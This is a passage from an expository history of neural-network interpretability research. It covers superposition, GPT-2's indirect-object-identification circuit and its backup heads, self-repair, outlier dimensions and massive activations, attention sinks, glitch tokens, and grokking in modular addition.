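Trained toy networks behaved much as this reasoning suggests. When they had to represent five features with two numbers, they stored only the two most important features if all five were common. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, they stored four, as two pairs of arrows pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, they stored all five, with the arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon. The transitions between dropping a feature, storing it in shared space and giving it its own dimension were abrupt. Elhage and colleagues also showed that a small network can compute absolute values while its features are in superposition.

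These experiments show that superposition occurs in small ReLU networks trained on artificial data. The researchers knew the features because they had created them, and they assumed that features are rare and outnumber the neurons. Nobody has a list of the true features in InceptionV1 or a language model. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and suspected that the neat geometry was partly specific to their set-up. Superposition also depends on more than rarity. In similar toy networks, *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found that changing weight decay, a training setting that keeps weights small, changed the degree of superposition.

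Superposition is therefore a good candidate mechanism for polysemantic neurons in general, and it led many researchers to use sparse autoencoders. But no one has shown that it causes neuron 4e:55 to respond to both cats and cars.

### Choosing between Mary and John

Researchers could study two anomalies in attention heads in more detail. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, predicts the next word after text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. This task is called indirect object identification (IOI).

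A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Across 100,000 sentences, the right name's logit exceeded the wrong name's by 3.56 on average, a gap that makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

Wang and colleagues traced this gap back through the model using path patching, a version of activation patching that changes what one component passes to another while leaving its other routes alone. They found a circuit of 26 heads in seven groups. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, and others use that signal to steer later heads away from "John". Three name-mover heads, numbered 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 by layer and head, then attend to "Mary" and raise its logit. When the researchers simulated a name mover attending to a single name, that name was among its top five outputs more than 95% of the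 time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, also attended to "Mary" but lowered its logit. Wang and colleagues could only speculate that these negative heads help the model hedge, because training heavily penalises confident mistakes.

The other surprise came when they ablated all three name movers, replacing each one's output with its average over sentences containing three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads began supplying the right name. They called the eight most influential of these heads "backup name movers". Before the ablation, four of the eight had closely resembled name movers, two had copied both names equally, and two had favoured "John". Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from training with dropout, which would reward a network for coping with missing parts.

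The circuit only partly explained even this one task. On its own, it achieved 87% of the full model's logit difference. But when the researchers searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, they found a discrepancy of up to 3.09, almost the size of the whole effect. The model evidently contained relevant parts that the circuit left out.

### The negative head

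McDougall, Conmy and colleagues explained head 10.7 in *Copy Suppression* (2023) by studying what it does on ordinary web text. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love", since words that have appeared in a text often appear again. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". In the IOI sentences, the name movers copy "Mary" from earlier in the text. The head lowers "Mary" because it is a copied word, and opposes the right answer only because "Mary" is also that answer.

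Much of the evidence came directly from the weights. For 84.7% of the tokens in the model's vocabulary, when the head attends to the token, that token is among the ten whose logits the head lowers most. For 95.7%, when the model predicts the token, the head attends to it more than to any other token.

McDougall and colleagues then measured how much of the head's behaviour this mechanism covers. They ablated everything in its output except its lowering of the tokens it attends to, and kept even that only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. They compared the resulting predictions with the original ones using D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical:

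share explained = 1 − D(only copy suppression left) / D(head's direct effect removed)

The result was 76.9%, which is high for a component studied on general text, but the attention part of the test was fairly lenient. A stricter version, which also limited what could guide the head's attention, recovered less. The account also doesn't predict how strongly the head will act in a given context.

The explanation extended beyond the sentences that prompted it. On repeated sequences of random tokens, head 10.7 did more than any other head in the model to suppress the token that had come next the first time. McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression in GPT-2 Medium and, in weaker form, in the Pythia models. They left open why training produces such heads. Removing 10.7's direct effect turns GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to underconfident, which fits the hedging idea, but they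 cautioned that this could be a side effect.

### The backups

Copy suppression also explains part of how the model compensates when the name movers are removed. With nothing predicting "Mary", the negative heads have less to suppress, and their reduced opposition makes up for some of the loss. McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of the compensation on IOI sentences to the two negative heads. The backup heads instead attend less to a name while the name movers are copying it, and more once the copying stops. Most backup heads responded much the same when the researchers removed the predicted name's direction from the name movers' output, which suggests that they respond mainly to some other signal, but that signal remained unknown.

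Compensation of this kind is called self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found it in a Google DeepMind model with 7 billion weights, using 1,209 factual prompts such as one asking for Honus Wagner's sport. When they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the leading answer's logit, also lowered it less. For ablations in the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the drop in the logit.

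DeepMind had trained this model without dropout, so dropout cannot be necessary for self-repair, although it may still contribute in GPT-2. Backups seem like a waste of weights, because a model never encounters an ablation in normal use. McGrath and colleagues conjectured that training itself occasionally breaks a component, which would favour networks that still work without it, but they listed the cause of self-repair among their open questions.

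Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, showed that some of the puzzle comes from the ablation. They removed single heads from several model families on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right token's logit but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's direct contribution.

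Some of the self-repair came from the normalisation step in which a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size before computing the logits. Removing a helpful head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions become larger, including those that support the right answer. On average, this restored very roughly 30% of a head's direct effect. No other component has replaced the head's function, so this share of self-repair is best regarded as an artifact of the ablation.

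Another source of apparent repair resembles copy suppression. Suppose one component adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net contribution of 0.3. If a researcher deletes the first component, the logit falls by only 0.3. The other 0.7 looks like repair, but the neuron has only stopped subtracting it. Rushing and Nanda also saw the "backup" heads moving names in ordinary text, so the label described only their role in one task.

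They doubted that self-repair had a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does, and that the explanation is opposition already present before any ablation. They adjusted a signal gradually instead of deleting a component. In four models judging whether statements were true, they varied the main true-or-false signal from its normal value (λ = 1) through neutral (λ = 0) to its opposite (λ = −1). A dormant backup should do nothing until the signal becomes weak enough and then switch on. A component that is always opposing the signal should change in proportion to it:

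contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the component contributes when the signal is neutral, and a negative γ means it opposes the signal. Of 81 later components, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the signal. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted responses at intermediate doses fairly well. In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads the method could reach followed the same rule, and all seven opposed the signal. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response they checked to normalisation, far below the earlier 30%, though the tasks and measures differ too much for a direct comparison.

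This is good evidence against a hidden switch in most of the components tested, but it is less clear that it covers every backup head. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, ranked GPT-2 small's heads by how much more each one mattered after the name movers were removed. Their ranking placed a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model and 50% for chance. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular. The 94% somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because Wang and colleagues originally identified the eight backups with a similar test.

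Gong and colleagues also proved that a completely dormant backup head can look identical to an irrelevant head in every measurement of the intact model that examines one head at a time. Only removing the main heads can distinguish the two.

Opposition between components is common even in models that nobody has ablated. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that adjacent layers partly cancel each other's output in five of seven model families. This cancellation was absent at the start of training and grew as training continued. It was also absent in GPT-2, so it can't explain the negative heads there. No one yet knows why training produces so much opposition. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that further training on IOI sentences increased the self-repair of name mover 9.9, but offers only a hypothesis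 about the cause.

### A dip below chance

The most recent anomaly in this line of work appears during training. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) tested saved versions of three Pythia models on the IOI task, counting how often each gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. Accuracy started near 50%, which is chance, then fell well below that before ending near 100%. The 160-million-weight model reached its lowest accuracy, 31.7%, after 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, while its predictions of ordinary text were steadily improving. Accuracy also dipped in all nine additional training runs, which used different random seeds, data orders or starting weights, with an average low of 27.7%.

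Dahiya and Blondin attribute the dip to two abilities that develop at different times. Early in training, some heads already copy the repeated name, "John", towards the output, but the head that later suppresses it is barely active.

They tested the copying part of this account at the low point of each model. They chose the harmful heads on one set of sentences, then replaced those heads' outputs on other sentences with averages from prompts in which no name was repeated. This moved the logit difference towards the right answer by 0.29 to 0.80 in the three models, and by 0.18 in a separately trained fourth. When they changed the name that these heads read at John's first mention, the heads' support moved to the new name, as copying predicts.

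For the suppression half, they identified the head that helps most at the end of training and traced it back through training. In the smallest model, the head gave less than 1% of its attention to the second "John" at the low point and 85% a thousand steps later. They then transplanted only the head's final weights into the early model, which raised accuracy from 32% to 69%. Across the three models, the transplant closed 35% to 68% of the gap between the early and final logit differences.

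The transplant is unusually direct evidence that what one head later learns is enough to undo much of the error. It also shows that other parts of the model contribute to the recovery. At the low point of the dip, the smallest model rarely predicted the wrong name outright, since its top prediction was neither name on almost 99% of prompts. Other models, including OLMo and two separately trained versions of GPT-2, showed related reversals, but not necessarily through the same mechanism. Why copying develops first remains unexplained. Finding out would probably mean changing the training data or intervening during training.

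### What made these cases tractable

Open weights made much of this research possible. Because anyone can download GPT-2 small, several groups could examine the same heads over four years, and others used the same circuit to test subspace patching, which changes only selected directions in an activation. McDougall and colleagues read the weights of head 10.7, which let them check nearly every token in the vocabulary, far more than a set of test sentences could cover. Researchers could not have seen the dip without the versions of Pythia saved during training.

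It also helped that the anomalies belonged to named components. Another researcher can check in an afternoon whether head 10.7 lowers the score of the correct name, and a later explanation must account for that result.

The explanations then led to predictions that experiments could disprove. The dropout hypothesis was wrong, but it was specific enough that a single model trained without dropout could count against it. The IOI circuit passed a similar test. If the model finds the answer by ruling out repeated names, then repeating "Mary" should make it choose the wrong name more often. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", and the model ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When they repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%. They acknowledged that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

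Neuron 4e:55 is a named neuron in a network with public weights, but superposition does not predict its particular triggers. The theory implies that some neurons will respond to unrelated things, but not that the same neuron will respond to both cats and cars.

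## 2021 to 2026: Oversized activations, attention sinks and glitch tokens

The theory of the residual stream predicts that no single number in the stream should stand out, which is a firmer prediction than superposition makes. From 2021 on, researchers kept finding numbers that did stand out, which they called outlier dimensions, rogue dimensions, outlier features and massive activations. It took years to work out how these findings were related. In all of this work, a dimension, coordinate or channel is one fixed position in the list of numbers for each token, such as the 308th.

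### Outliers in BERT and GPT-2

Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, examined LayerNorm, the step that ends each layer of BERT. LayerNorm shifts and rescales a token's numbers so that they have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It then gives each dimension its own learned scaling factor γ and bias β:

y = γ · (x − mean) / standard deviation + β

The researchers looked for dimensions in which both γ and β were at least three standard deviations from their averages in at least half of the layers. Two of BERT-base's 768 dimensions qualified, numbers 308 and 381.

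They then set γ and β to zero for one outlier at a time. In RoBERTa, a variant of BERT with 12 layers, this changes only 24 weights, yet the model's error at guessing hidden words rose from 1.99 to 5.23. Doing the same to an ordinary dimension gave 2.03. With both of RoBERTa's outliers disabled, the error reached 7.85. (Kovaleva and colleagues write that 24 weights almost quadruple the error, but by their own table that takes 48.)

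Disabling both outliers in BERT-base after fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task, lowered its score on a test of sentence similarity by 44.1 points. Disabling them before fine-tuning lowered the score by only 1.6 points, so fine-tuning could evidently adjust other weights to compensate. Two public releases of the same BERT-base design had their outliers in different places and with opposite signs, which suggested that the position was an accident of training. Kovaleva and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 and wrote that it was not clear why the outliers emerge.

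The same year, *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) offered a clue to their purpose: such "rogue dimensions" respond mainly to full stops and to whatever token comes first. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, the average cosine similarity between first tokens was above 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. For tokens elsewhere, the averages were 0.62 and 0.56 respectively. The activations at the first token are therefore almost the same whether a text starts with "The" or "Bananas". Researchers who used cosine similarity to compare a model's representations were mostly comparing a few oversized activations.

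### Six dimensions that broke 8-bit arithmetic

The outliers next appeared as an engineering problem. In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) wanted to run large models with 8-bit whole numbers, which take half the memory of the usual 16-bit numbers. The simplest method divides a set of numbers by the largest, multiplies by 127 and rounds. If the largest number is 2, the rounding step is 2/127, or about 0.016, and a value of 0.2 barely changes. If the set also contains a 60, the step is about 0.47, and 0.2 rounds to zero.

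Dettmers and colleagues measured the effect of rounding on perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Simple rounding raised perplexity from 14.43 to 15.11 in a model with 2.7 billion weights, and from 12.45 to 19.08 in one with 13 billion. At about 6.7 billion weights, outliers had spread to every layer. A single passage of text produced some 150,000 of them, all in the same six dimensions. Setting those six dimensions to zero made perplexity 600% to 1,000% worse, while zeroing six random dimensions made it about 0.1% worse. Keeping the outlier dimensions in 16 bits and rounding everything else brought the 13-billion-weight model back to 12.45, although no one knew what the outliers were for.

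### Why no coordinate should be special

In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) at Anthropic asked why the outliers line up with single coordinates. Every layer reads from and writes to the stream through weight matrices, which can absorb any rotation of the stream. A network that keeps a feature in coordinate 5 is therefore equivalent to one that spreads it over every coordinate, and there are vastly more ways to spread it.

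In a residual stream with d coordinates, a vector in a random direction has about 1/√d of its length along each coordinate. The model that Elhage and colleagues studied had 1,280 coordinates, so a feature of size 100 should add about 2.8 to a typical coordinate. But in a typical layer they found 20 to 60 coordinates with values above 6, far out in the tail of the distribution.

To avoid depending on a threshold, the researchers measured kurtosis, the average fourth power of the numbers' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. Kurtosis is 3 for a bell curve and rises when a few values are extreme. It should be about 3 for a randomly oriented residual stream. The model's activations had a much higher kurtosis, which dropped to almost exactly 3 when the researchers rotated them at random. The high kurtosis therefore came from the activations' alignment with the coordinates.

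LayerNorm was an obvious possible cause of the outliers, because it treats each coordinate separately. Elhage and colleagues trained a model with a version of LayerNorm that does not subtract the mean and uses one scaling factor for all coordinates, so it works the same way when the coordinates are rotated. The model performed just as well, and its outliers were if anything more extreme.

Other researchers had suspected that finite precision was the cause. Computers store a limited number of digits, so adding a very large number to a small one loses some of the small one's digits. A network might therefore perform better if it kept its large features in their own coordinates. But when Elhage and colleagues randomly rotated a finished model's weights, its loss of 3.02 barely changed.

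They then built rotations into the training. One model had the same fixed rotation between the stream and every layer. The stream's kurtosis was about 3, but heavy tails like the original's appeared in the coordinates in which the layers computed. Another model had a separate rotation for every read and every write, and the outliers nearly disappeared. Both models predicted text as well as the original. The outliers therefore seem to arise only when many layers work in the same coordinates, and the model does not need them for precision.

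That left the optimizer, the rule that uses gradients to update the weights. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves the weights along the gradient. Adam, the usual choice for language models, also divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradients. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (1, 0). Adam's first step is then about (s, 0), where s is the step size. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the same gradient becomes (0.71, 0.71) and Adam's step becomes about (s, s), which is 1.4 times as long. SGD would take the same step either way. Adam was the strongest remaining influence that depended on the choice of axes, but Elhage and colleagues blamed it only provisionally because they had identified it by elimination.

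Two researchers later compared Adam and SGD directly in a small replication, using each to train the same 12-million-weight model on simple children's stories. Kurtosis climbed more than 100 above the normal value of 3 with Adam but stayed at about 3 with SGD. SGD needed roughly 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, so few people would repeat this with a large model. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) cites a larger test of a different kind by Park and colleagues, who replaced Adam with an optimizer chosen to avoid special coordinates. They trained a model with 1.4 billion weights on a trillion tokens, and the usual outliers did not appear.

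This is good evidence that Adam aligns the outliers with coordinates, but weaker evidence about why activations in the residual stream grow so large. The SGD model could contain a huge activation too, since one pointing in a random direction would also have a kurtosis of 3.

The evidence for a threshold at 6.7 billion weights is weaker. Elhage and colleagues found many outliers in a model with 200 million weights, a size at which Dettmers had seen them only inconsistently. McClendon and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Ahmadian and colleagues, which found that outliers depend on training conditions and are not simply a result of model size.

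### Attention sinks and the softmax

Also in 2023, Xiao and colleagues described a seemingly separate oddity in which many attention heads give most of their attention to the first token, whatever it is. They called such tokens attention sinks and used them by keeping a model's first few tokens in memory, which lets it process text stably past the length it was trained for.

The common explanation, which Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, summarise, is that a sink lets a head do nothing. A head gives every available token a score s and turns the scores into weights with the softmax function:

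weight of token j = e^(s_j) / Σ e^(s_k), summed over all available tokens k

The weights always add up to 1, so the head cannot give every token a weight of zero. Its output is the weighted average of vectors called values, one for each token.

In a simplified example, an attention head that copies names processes a text that has no name yet. The head can attend to four tokens. The first has a value of 0.1, and the other three each have a value of 10.

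| Situation | Scores | Weight on first token | Head's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No name, no sink | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 25% | 7.5 |
| No name, first token is a sink | 5, 0, 0, 0 | 98% | 0.3 |
| Fourth token is a name | 5, 0, 0, 9 | 2% | 9.8 |

Until a name appears, the attention sink lets the head write almost nothing into the residual stream instead of a meaningless 7.5. Once a name appears, the head works normally. This requires the first token to have a small value, and Chen and colleagues confirmed that sink tokens have small values in their own models.

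If heads use attention sinks to switch themselves off, giving them another way to do so should make sinks unnecessary. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested this in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) by training models with 7 billion weights from scratch. In the ordinary version, 46% of heads had a sink. Adding a gate to each head that could reduce its output depending on the current activations cut this to 6.4% without making predictions worse. A gate with one fixed setting per head only cut it to 41%. The large drop therefore depends on heads being able to switch off for some inputs and not others, as the no-op account predicts.

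Barbero and colleagues proposed another explanation in 2025, that attending to the first token stops information from different tokens blending too much as it passes through many layers. This is compatible with the earlier proposal, since a head that adds nothing to a token's representation also mixes in no information from other tokens.

Oversized activations also appear in image transformers, which process pictures as patches instead of words. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), Darcet and colleagues found them on patches of plain background. When they trained models with a few extra blank tokens, called registers, the oversized activations disappeared from the patches. The parallel with language models is imperfect because the image models were apparently storing information in these patches. A probe could classify the whole picture more accurately from one of them than from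 an ordinary patch.

### Massive activations, and what they are not

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) connected oversized activations with attention sinks. McClendon and colleagues report that the paper defines an activation as massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median in its layer. These activations occur in a few fixed dimensions, mostly at the first token or at punctuation, and hardly change from one text to another. They seem to act as constants that the attention heads depend on. In the paper's experiments, massive activations did not form when the architecture included trainable constants for this purpose.

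The first token and the full stop had also set off the rogue dimensions of 2021, but not all outliers are limited to special tokens. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) studied dimensions in the last layer that are extreme for at least half of all inputs. Pythia-12B has 36 of them among its 5,120 dimensions. Setting these 36 to zero lowered the model's accuracy at predicting the next word from 43.0% to 34.3% and widened the range of words it used. Removing 36 random dimensions instead changed accuracy by no more than 0.1%. When everything except the 36 outliers was set to zero, the model predicted only 195 different tokens over 50,000 passages, most often "the".

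These last-layer outliers therefore push the model towards common words, which is a reasonable default. The result held for five of the eight models. Removing the outliers hardly mattered in OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, and it made Stable-12B use fewer different words instead of more.

The average activation over ordinary text is another large, constant part of the residual stream. In *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction*, Tuomi (2026) removed this average at layer 10 of Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion weights. About nine times as many feed-forward units then responded strongly, whereas removing the same amount along a random direction had little effect. The experiment did not alter the first 16 tokens, so it does not concern the attention sink. A copy of the network with random weights, a null control that most of this literature lacks, did not respond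 to the removal.

### Spikes without sinks, and sinks without spikes

An open question in 2026 was whether and how massive activations and attention sinks cause each other. Sun and colleagues, who call massive activations spikes, traced them through Llama and Qwen models. In one or two early layers, the feed-forward block's output grows with the square of how well its input matches a certain direction. The first token matches because it has no earlier tokens to attend to, so attention applies the same simple transformation to it every time. In all seven models they examined, more than 98% of the vocabulary caused a spike in the first position, but rarely anywhere else. Later layers only add to the residual stream, so the spike stays until a layer near the end adds roughly its opposite.

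Normalisation links oversized activations to sinks. In most current models, each layer reads a normalised copy of the stream but adds its own output without normalising it, an arrangement known as pre-norm. Suppose a token has 4,096 numbers, one of them 1,000 and the rest 1. Normalisation divides them all by their root mean square, about 15.7, which turns the 1,000 into 64 and every 1 into 0.06. The next layer's input then contains little except the spike, whatever the token was. Heads can easily learn to pick out a token that always looks the same, and so to use it as a sink.

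Sun and colleagues then retrained the model with one change at a time:

| Change | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation of each block's output | 44.7% | 520 |
| A bounded function in place of normalisation | 61.0% | 153 |
| Input-dependent gate on each head | 6.4% | 186 |
| No weight decay | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Training only on predictions at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

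In the row with extra normalisation, spikes shrank by 86%, the sinks stayed, and the model predicted text slightly better than before. In the last row, most of the sinks disappeared and spikes were ten times as large, so neither phenomenon requires the other. Sun and colleagues conclude that the two occur together because of the way most models are built, and that sinks mainly help a head concentrate on nearby text.

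### A single originating layer

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) locates the origin more narrowly. In each model examined, the first token's activations jump in one early layer, between the second and the seventh. In Qwen3-4B it is layer 7. The normalisation before the feed-forward part favours the first token there, and the feed-forward part then amplifies it enormously.

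In their main test, Shi and colleagues removed each of these components from that layer. Without the normalisation step, the massive activation still appeared but was much smaller. Without the feed-forward part, it still arose in the middle of the network and then faded in deeper layers. They take this to mean that the feed-forward part creates and sustains the massive activation. But since a large activation still arose without that part, the layer cannot be the only possible source, which makes the title a bit too strong.

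They also argue that massive activations cause sinks, and that the softmax does not. As evidence, they report that masking some dimensions of the first token after the critical layer weakened the sinks and raised the average test score slightly, from 64.4 to 64.9. Masking every dimension lowered the average to 37.9, so the model was clearly using the token in some way.

### A brake on the training signal

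Chen and colleagues start from a puzzle about pre-norm models. The size of an activation has little direct effect on what the model computes, because every layer receives a normalised copy of the activations. Size does matter during training, when gradients pass backwards through the network to indicate how each activation should have differed.

Attention carries gradients back along the same routes by which it carried values forward. For one head, the gradient that reaches the value of token j is

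gradient at j = Σ (weight that token t gave to j) × (gradient at t), summed over j and all later tokens t

If 1,000 tokens each give the first token an attention weight of 0.9, and each sends back a gradient of 1 in the same direction, the first token receives a total gradient of 900. If the directions are random, the gradients partly cancel and the total is about 28, which is still large for one token. In the models Chen and colleagues measured, the first token's gradient was typically 10 to 100 times the average for the next 31 tokens.

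Normalisation can reduce the gradients that accumulate at attention sinks. During backpropagation, it divides a token's gradient by roughly the size of the token's activations, so activations ten times larger make the gradient about ten times smaller. On this account, massive activations grow because they reduce the gradient that reaches earlier layers from the sinks.

To test the idea, Chen and colleagues scaled down small values in each head, which also scales down the gradients passing through them. Sink tokens have small values, so this mostly affects the sinks. In a model with 300 million weights, the first token's excess gradient fell from about 40 times the average to 5.6 times. The massive activations shrank, but the sinks remained. Because the change also altered the model's ordinary computation, they trained another model in which they changed only the gradients, and the massive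 activations shrank there too. This is strong evidence that gradients can drive massive activations, though the gradient-only test used just one small model.

### A life cycle during training

McClendon and colleagues tracked massive activations across training checkpoints and found that chance determines which dimensions carry them. Three versions of Pythia-410M, trained from different random seeds, had no dimension in common among their top three. In the original run, the dimensions that finished on top were already there by about step 4,000 of 143,000 and stayed there. The variation between seeds is consistent with the two BERT releases, which have outliers in different places.

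Their decisive experiment tested weight decay, which keeps weights small. They took a small model near its peak and continued training it with and without weight decay. The median activation size kept rising without weight decay and fell by 11% with it. The massive activation levelled off with weight decay instead of falling, but across a range of settings its peak was roughly proportional to one over the square root of the decay, so quadrupling the decay roughly halved the peak.

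They also tested the gradient account by removing large dimensions one at a time. The gradient depended on the combined size of the token's activations, and the largest dimension had no special role. Without Adam's rescaling, the gradients on the large dimensions were too weak to withstand weight decay. It is still unknown why some large dimensions survive while others collapse, because the two groups looked alike on every measure they tried.

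### Where the explanations conflict

The four accounts agree on several points. Sun and Shi independently place the jump in layer 7 of Qwen3-8B. McClendon's finding about weight decay in small models matches Sun's result for a 7-billion-parameter model, whose spikes tripled without weight decay. The optimizer explains why the large values fall on single coordinates, and the random seed determines which ones.

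The clearest conflict is over whether attention sinks depend on massive activations. Shi and colleagues hold that they do, but Sun and Chen each trained models that kept their sinks after the massive activations had shrunk. Retraining is a better test of necessity than Shi's masking, which shows only that interfering with massive activations affects a finished model that has learned to use them.

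Sun's long-context result seems to conflict with Chen's account. If massive activations grow in response to sinks, a model with far fewer sinks should have smaller massive activations, but its largest activation was ten times as big. The two may still be compatible, because the table counts heads, not gradients, and leaving out the early predictions also changes the gradients. Measuring the first token's gradient in such a model would help settle the question. Chen and colleagues also caution that they studied only Llama-like models, and that data, optimizer and numerical precision may all contribute.

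### Glitch tokens

In Llama 2 7B, 113 of the 32,000 vocabulary entries caused no spike in first position. Sun and colleagues found that such exceptions are mostly rare characters whose embeddings, the numbers that represent a token as it enters the network, had stayed close to their random starting values. Tokens that a model had rarely seen in training had already produced a better-known anomaly, glitch tokens.

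In February 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins published *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* on the forum LessWrong. They had been grouping the embeddings of GPT models by similarity when they noticed strange strings near the centre of the whole set, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and " petertodd". When they asked GPT-3 models to repeat these strings, the models gave evasive answers, insults or unrelated words. One model replaced " SolidGoldMagikarp" with "distribute".

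The main explanation, which came quickly, was that the model had tokens for strings it had almost never been trained on. Developers fix a model's vocabulary before training by giving frequent strings in a sample of text their own tokens. Several of the strange strings were the names of Reddit users who posted constantly in a forum devoted to counting upwards. These names were apparently common in the sample but almost absent from the training text.

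In *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), Sander Land and Max Bartolo used this explanation to predict, from a model's weights alone, which tokens would fail. At every training step, a model learns to lower the scores of tokens that did not come next. Tokens that never appear receive nearly the same updates, so their output vectors end up alike. Land and Bartolo started from tokens that were certain to be unused and looked for others with similar vectors. For models that store input embeddings separately, they looked for unusually short input embeddings. They then tested the candidates by asking each model to repeat them, and found under-trained tokens in many model families.

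Under-training accounts for the failure to repeat a string, but not for everything that people reported. Rumbelow and Watkins saw some models give different answers to the same prompt even at a setting meant to remove randomness. Tiny rounding differences could cause this when two answers are almost tied, but nobody has shown that they did. Watkins later reported that GPT-3 tended to associate " petertodd" with villains and tyranny, and " Leilan" with goddesses. Under-training explains why a token has no settled meaning, but it doesn't explain these particular associations.

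The themes might come from a few appearances in the training data, from parts of the names, or from the selection of striking answers. As a null control, researchers could feed a model made-up embeddings from the same region and have someone sort the answers by theme without knowing which came from the made-up embeddings. OpenAI withdrew these GPT-3 models in January 2024, so outside researchers can no longer run this control on them.

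## 2022 to 2025: Small networks that were reverse-engineered more than once

Several groups studied nearly identical small networks and gave different explanations of how they work. These networks should be easier to understand than GPT-3, because they are small enough that anyone can train them on one graphics card, run them on every possible input and inspect every weight.

### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in tables of arithmetic. Much of it was modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so that 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. They trained one network on half of all division problems modulo 97. Within 1,000 training steps it answered nearly all of them correctly, but it could not do the other half. It barely improved on those until about step 100,000, and it needed close to a million steps to get nearly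 all of them right.

The researchers named this late jump grokking. It was an anomaly because people who train networks expect little improvement, if any, after a network has memorised its examples. The delay depended strongly on the amount of training data. In a permutation task, when the network was trained on 25% to 30% of the table, removing another 1% made it take 40% to 50% longer to generalise.

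Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced it in tasks with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it from arithmetic tasks. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression, which doesn't use a neural network. These results help explain why a network generalizes late, but they don't show what it has learned when it does.

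### Addition by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked this out for a one-layer transformer that adds modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network places each number on a circle, at an angle of w times the number, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. It then combines the two angles using identities from school trigonometry:

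cos w(a+b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin w(a+b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

Finally, it gives every candidate answer c a score:

cos w(a+b−c) = cos w(a+b) · cos wc + sin w(a+b) · sin wc

The score is highest, at 1, when c is the right answer.

An example is 10 + 3 on a 12-hour clock, where each hour is 30°. The number 10 is at 300°, with a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of −0.87. The number 3 is at 90°, with a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1. The identities give a cosine of 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87 and a sine of −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is 30°, or 1 o'clock. Candidate 1 scores 0.87² + 0.5² = 1. Candidate 2 scores 0.87, and candidate 7, on the opposite side, scores −1.

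With 113 numbers on the circle and a frequency of 1, the neighbour of the right answer would score 0.998, too close to the right answer's 1 to separate them easily. The network instead used the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If they count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total and its immediate neighbours score about −2.

This formula explained 95% of the variation in the network's logits. The network performed at chance level without the five frequencies, and removing everything else from the logits cut its loss, a measure of error, by 70%.

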